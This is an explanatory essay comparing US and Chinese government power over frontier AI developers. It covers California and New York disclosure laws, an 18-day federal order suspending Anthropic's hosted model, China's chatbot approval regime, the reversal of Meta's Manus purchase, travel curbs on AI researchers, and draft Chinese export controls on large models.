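American state laws mainly require companies to disclose risks. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could help officials learn about systems the public never sees. The maximum penalty is $1 million per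 violation, equal to about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version would have prohibited a company from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law.

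California's and New York's laws could still matter in an emergency, because a government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about. But neither state has given its officials a general power to halt a frontier model, and both may have to defend their existing powers. The Justice Department's new task force has taken over the work of one announced in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

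### How far the power over a hosted model reaches

The Fable order is the best evidence so far against the claim that private funding puts frontier AI beyond government control. Anthropic didn't need federal money and openly disagreed with the order, but hundreds of millions of people lost access to its newest public model within hours. The order worked because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, and because Anthropic chose to obey the law while it negotiated.

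If Anthropic had instead released Fable 5 as an open-weight model on 9 June, people could have downloaded the weights for three days before the order arrived, and their copies would have kept working afterwards. The government might have punished anyone in the United States who kept sharing the weights, but this would have had far less effect abroad.

The order also did little to direct research. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models, which probably disrupted some projects, and a longer ban might have slowed the company considerably because American laboratories employ so many foreign researchers. But the government did not tell Anthropic what to train next or stop it from training. To do either, officials would need power over training itself. They would also need to know which run to stop, and a company can train a model for months before outsiders hear about it.

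The 18-day interruption also doesn't show that the government could keep a successful commercial model off the market for a year. Customers put up with a short interruption, and many could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor. A long ban would have given Anthropic strong reason to seek a court ruling and enough time to get one. Its foreign customers would also have had time to move permanently to other models, including Chinese ones that the Commerce Department cannot switch off.

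## How China controls AI companies it does not own

The Chinese government can take a Chinese model off the market inside China, and it had clear legal powers to do so well before Washington improvised its order against Fable 5. Yet private or publicly traded companies run most of the leading Chinese laboratories, compete fiercely and publish much of their work. This suggests that private money and open publication do not put AI beyond a state's control.

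### Approval before launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The measures commit the state to giving development and security equal weight (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

Article 17 applies to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any public chatbot. The company must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It sends its application to the CAC's provincial office, which tests the model and forwards the application to the national office. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model has a shorter registration process.

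The Measures also cover training data and output. Article 7 requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Among other things, Article 4 bans output that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical document set numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers should reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, then check at least 4,000 samples of their training data by hand, of which at least 96% should be acceptable. The finished model must answer at least 90% of test questions acceptably and refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

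This system delayed the release of Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the private company Baidu. Baidu presented it in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first approvals came through. American officials had no similar power to block ChatGPT. The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, so established companies can evidently get approval.

But Article 2 of China's main AI regulation exempts companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. So even this regulation gives officials no general power to approve or forbid a training run.

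### Data reviews, party channels and state money

The CAC can also control a company through rules on the data it holds. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a year later, after the company had left the New York exchange. Since February 2022, a platform with personal data on more than a million users has had to pass a review before listing abroad.

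AI developers may now be getting similar attention. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September Gizmodo report that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

Communist Party influence is harder to trace. Chinese company law requires firms to support the activities of party branches, and the large technology companies have party committees. The Cairo Review lists these channels among Beijing's tools, along with informal "administrative guidance", but gives no example of a party committee changing what an AI laboratory researched. The evidence on small state shareholdings is better. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got to appoint one of its three directors. The US government owns 10% of Intel but has no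 board seat, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives.

State funds invest in some developers too. China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. That March, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, which does business abroad as Z.ai and has since listed in Hong Kong. DeepSeek, by contrast, got its funding from its founder's hedge fund. Both companies need the same approvals to offer a chatbot in China, so the state has power over them whether or not it has invested.

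### Compute and domestic chips

Chinese planners want the state to supply more of the country's compute. The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing central state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity. It also reports that the current five-year plan provides for public purchases of computing services, compute leasing, and national monitoring and allocation of capacity. A government that rents out scarce chips can favour laboratories that follow its priorities. This would matter most to start-ups, since Alibaba and ByteDance have large data centres of their own.

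Officials mostly give guidance on foreign chips in private. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. The government published neither instruction. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes President Trump saying that Beijing had refused to let companies buy the H200 because "they want to develop their own". Trump is not a neutral source, but his claim is consistent with the very small deliveries Kessler described to Congress in July. Since August, a Chinese developer that wants H200s has needed permission from both the US and Chinese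 governments.

The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites an estimate by the market-research firm IDC that Chinese chipmakers have 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators. American export controls must explain much of that share, so it doesn't measure how well Beijing's pressure works. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips is better evidence of what that pressure can achieve. Officials got a leading laboratory to change how it worked, but the chips weren't good enough, and the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training.

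### The Manus order

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human help. Its Chinese parent company, Butterfly Effect, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after an American venture capital firm led a funding round. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion, and completed the purchase early in 2026.

On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, announced that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it. Several Chinese regulators had been reviewing the deal since January, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. China blocked the deal even though Manus was registered in Singapore. IBTimes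 UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* attributes this to the technology's origin, since Manus had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan.

Meta unwound its purchase of Manus after China ordered it to, although someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mainly a warning to others. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other former shareholders were buying the company back. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, according to *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* in the state newspaper Global Times.

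The Chinese government reversed a completed deal between Meta, an American company, and Manus, which is registered in Singapore. The order, the separation and Manus's return to independence are all public, but why Meta complied is less clear. Although its social networks are blocked in China, Chinese advertisers bring it billions of dollars a year, and two of Manus's co-founders were reportedly unable to leave the country. The order determined who could own Manus, but there is no sign that officials told the company what to build. Manus also built its agent largely on other companies' models, so the case is only indirect evidence about control of frontier research.

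Beijing has reportedly extended its checks on foreign investment to AI developers. In April, IBTimes UK relayed reports that American investors would need Chinese government approval to invest in Moonshot, StepFun or ByteDance, and that regulators might restrict Chinese companies from listing in Hong Kong through offshore holding companies.

### Permission to leave

In March 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms in this way. The new restrictions reportedly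 depend on how important a person is to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not comment.

In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too. The lists remain unconfirmed, but on 15 September China published broader rules. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the rules allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Most of what is known about how China uses this power on AI staff comes from anonymous sources.

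The restrictions can also end. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that the two Manus co-founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September.

Exit controls, unlike visa refusals, keep researchers and their know-how in the country. But the controls probably also make ambitious engineers consider leaving before they are important enough to be put on a list.

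### Why the companies give their models away

Open publication has commercial advantages for a company that is behind its competitors. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that by publishing weights and model designs, Chinese developers gave up revenue but gained users, trust and a global reputation. A foreign bank that will not send its data to a server in Hangzhou can run a Chinese model on its own computers. Open weights also help with the chip shortage, because other companies' data centres serve some of the users.

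Recruitment is another reason to publish models openly. In his 2024 interview, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that a closed model gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that publishing earns a company respect and attracts talented people. Sutskever made a similar argument at OpenAI in 2016, though the Chinese state has much more power over DeepSeek than the US government had over OpenAI.

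The government also benefits from open models, which spread AI cheaply through Chinese industry and make foreign developers familiar with Chinese technology. Open models do little to weaken censorship, because anyone who hosts a downloaded model for the Chinese public still needs approval for the service. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi called for encouraging open source, but Webster notes that his next point was to "ensure security and controllability".

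Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that the government already had the regulatory power to restrict open releases, so its inaction suggests that officials did not think the risks justified using it. By April 2026, Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time. This looks more like business strategy than a response to official pressure, because DeepSeek and Moonshot then released new open models.

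### The draft export controls

In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed (republished in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that officials suggested punishing theft or leaks of AI systems under national security law.

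Three months later, on 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). MOFCOM said it had consulted the main companies, which fits the earlier report of meetings.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The bans would cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and AI that writes and mutates malicious code. The licence requirement would cover the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

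- It took at least 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which are mostly its weights.
- It ranks among the world's leading models.

Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* also treats these as alternatives and explains that the last one means a top-ten place on a leaderboard. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* instead describes the size test as an addition to a test for training on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. The law firm's reading is probably right, because it lists important data as a separate trigger with its own exceptions. On either reading, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size threshold. The ranking test would be awkward to apply, since a developer can't know before release how its model will rank,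 and a competitor's actions may move the model into or out of the top ten.

The method of export would matter as much as the model. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers to journalists, gives the proposed treatment of a model in the restricted category:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Has already published the weights or methods | Outside the controls |
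| Releases new open weights | Automatic licence |
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API or app | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The American order against Fable 5 did nearly the opposite. It cut off foreigners' use of a hosted model at a time when US export rules did not restrict published weights. China's draft is closer to Biden's abandoned diffusion rule, except that it would require developers releasing a covered open model to tell the government.

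Colville asks whether automatic licences will be just paperwork or a new way to control open models. The ministry promises that companies will be able to export as soon as they file. If it keeps that promise, little will change for Moonshot or Z.ai. But once the procedure exists, officials could exclude a particular kind of model from automatic approval without designing a new system.

The new catalogue was still a draft on 17 November, two days after comments closed, but the registration requirement had taken effect on 16 October. A company must register the recipient, the intended use and the expected price before it sells or licenses any of the 40 technologies abroad, or passes control of them to a foreign owner. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a scheme. In its view, the government is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

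### Steering and seizure

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers to steer its AI companies rather than seize them, because seizure would damage what makes them useful. The companies depend on elite engineers, commercial customers, competition and the freedom to experiment. Beijing also has less need to own them than Washington might, because it can already get much of what it wants through licences, procurement, infrastructure and advice that companies find hard to ignore.

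The record mostly supports this. The state has not taken over any leading laboratory. After forcing Meta to give up Manus, it let the founders keep running the company and investors buy back in. In October Manus raised more than $500 million. Press reports put its valuation at $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered. The draft export rules also allow for open releases and hosted services, which the companies depend on for foreign users.

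Travel limits and the Manus order fit the theory less well. The limits directly affect the researchers whose goodwill Beijing is supposed to be protecting. On the order, IBTimes UK quotes Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, as saying that "if you start in China, you stay in China", but founders could respond by starting elsewhere. Officials may have judged that losing some future founders was less dangerous than losing the present ones. If so, they care about incentives but will sacrifice them when they fear losing technology.

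The Cairo Review expected China to restrict overseas access to its models mainly in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan or one in which an American laboratory crossed a dangerous threshold while Chinese companies' interests diverged from the state's. But Beijing drafted such restrictions in a year when Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Anthropic's Mythos may have been alarming enough to trigger them, since Reuters' sources said Chinese officials feared the United States would use it to find weaknesses in Chinese software. If it wasn't, the controls are coming earlier than the Cairo Review expected.

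The theory is also hard to disprove, because almost anything short of expropriation can count as steering. A state-appointed manager at DeepSeek, or an order to Moonshot to abandon a line of research, would be strong evidence against it, but neither is publicly known to have happened. Strong state power over a company also does not always mean close military ties. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas American agencies use Claude in classified systems. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

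Private funding and open publication can exist under strong state control. DeepSeek is privately funded, publishes its methods and gives away its weights. But it needs approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and it has tried to train on the chips officials preferred. Some of its employees reportedly can't take a foreign holiday without permission.
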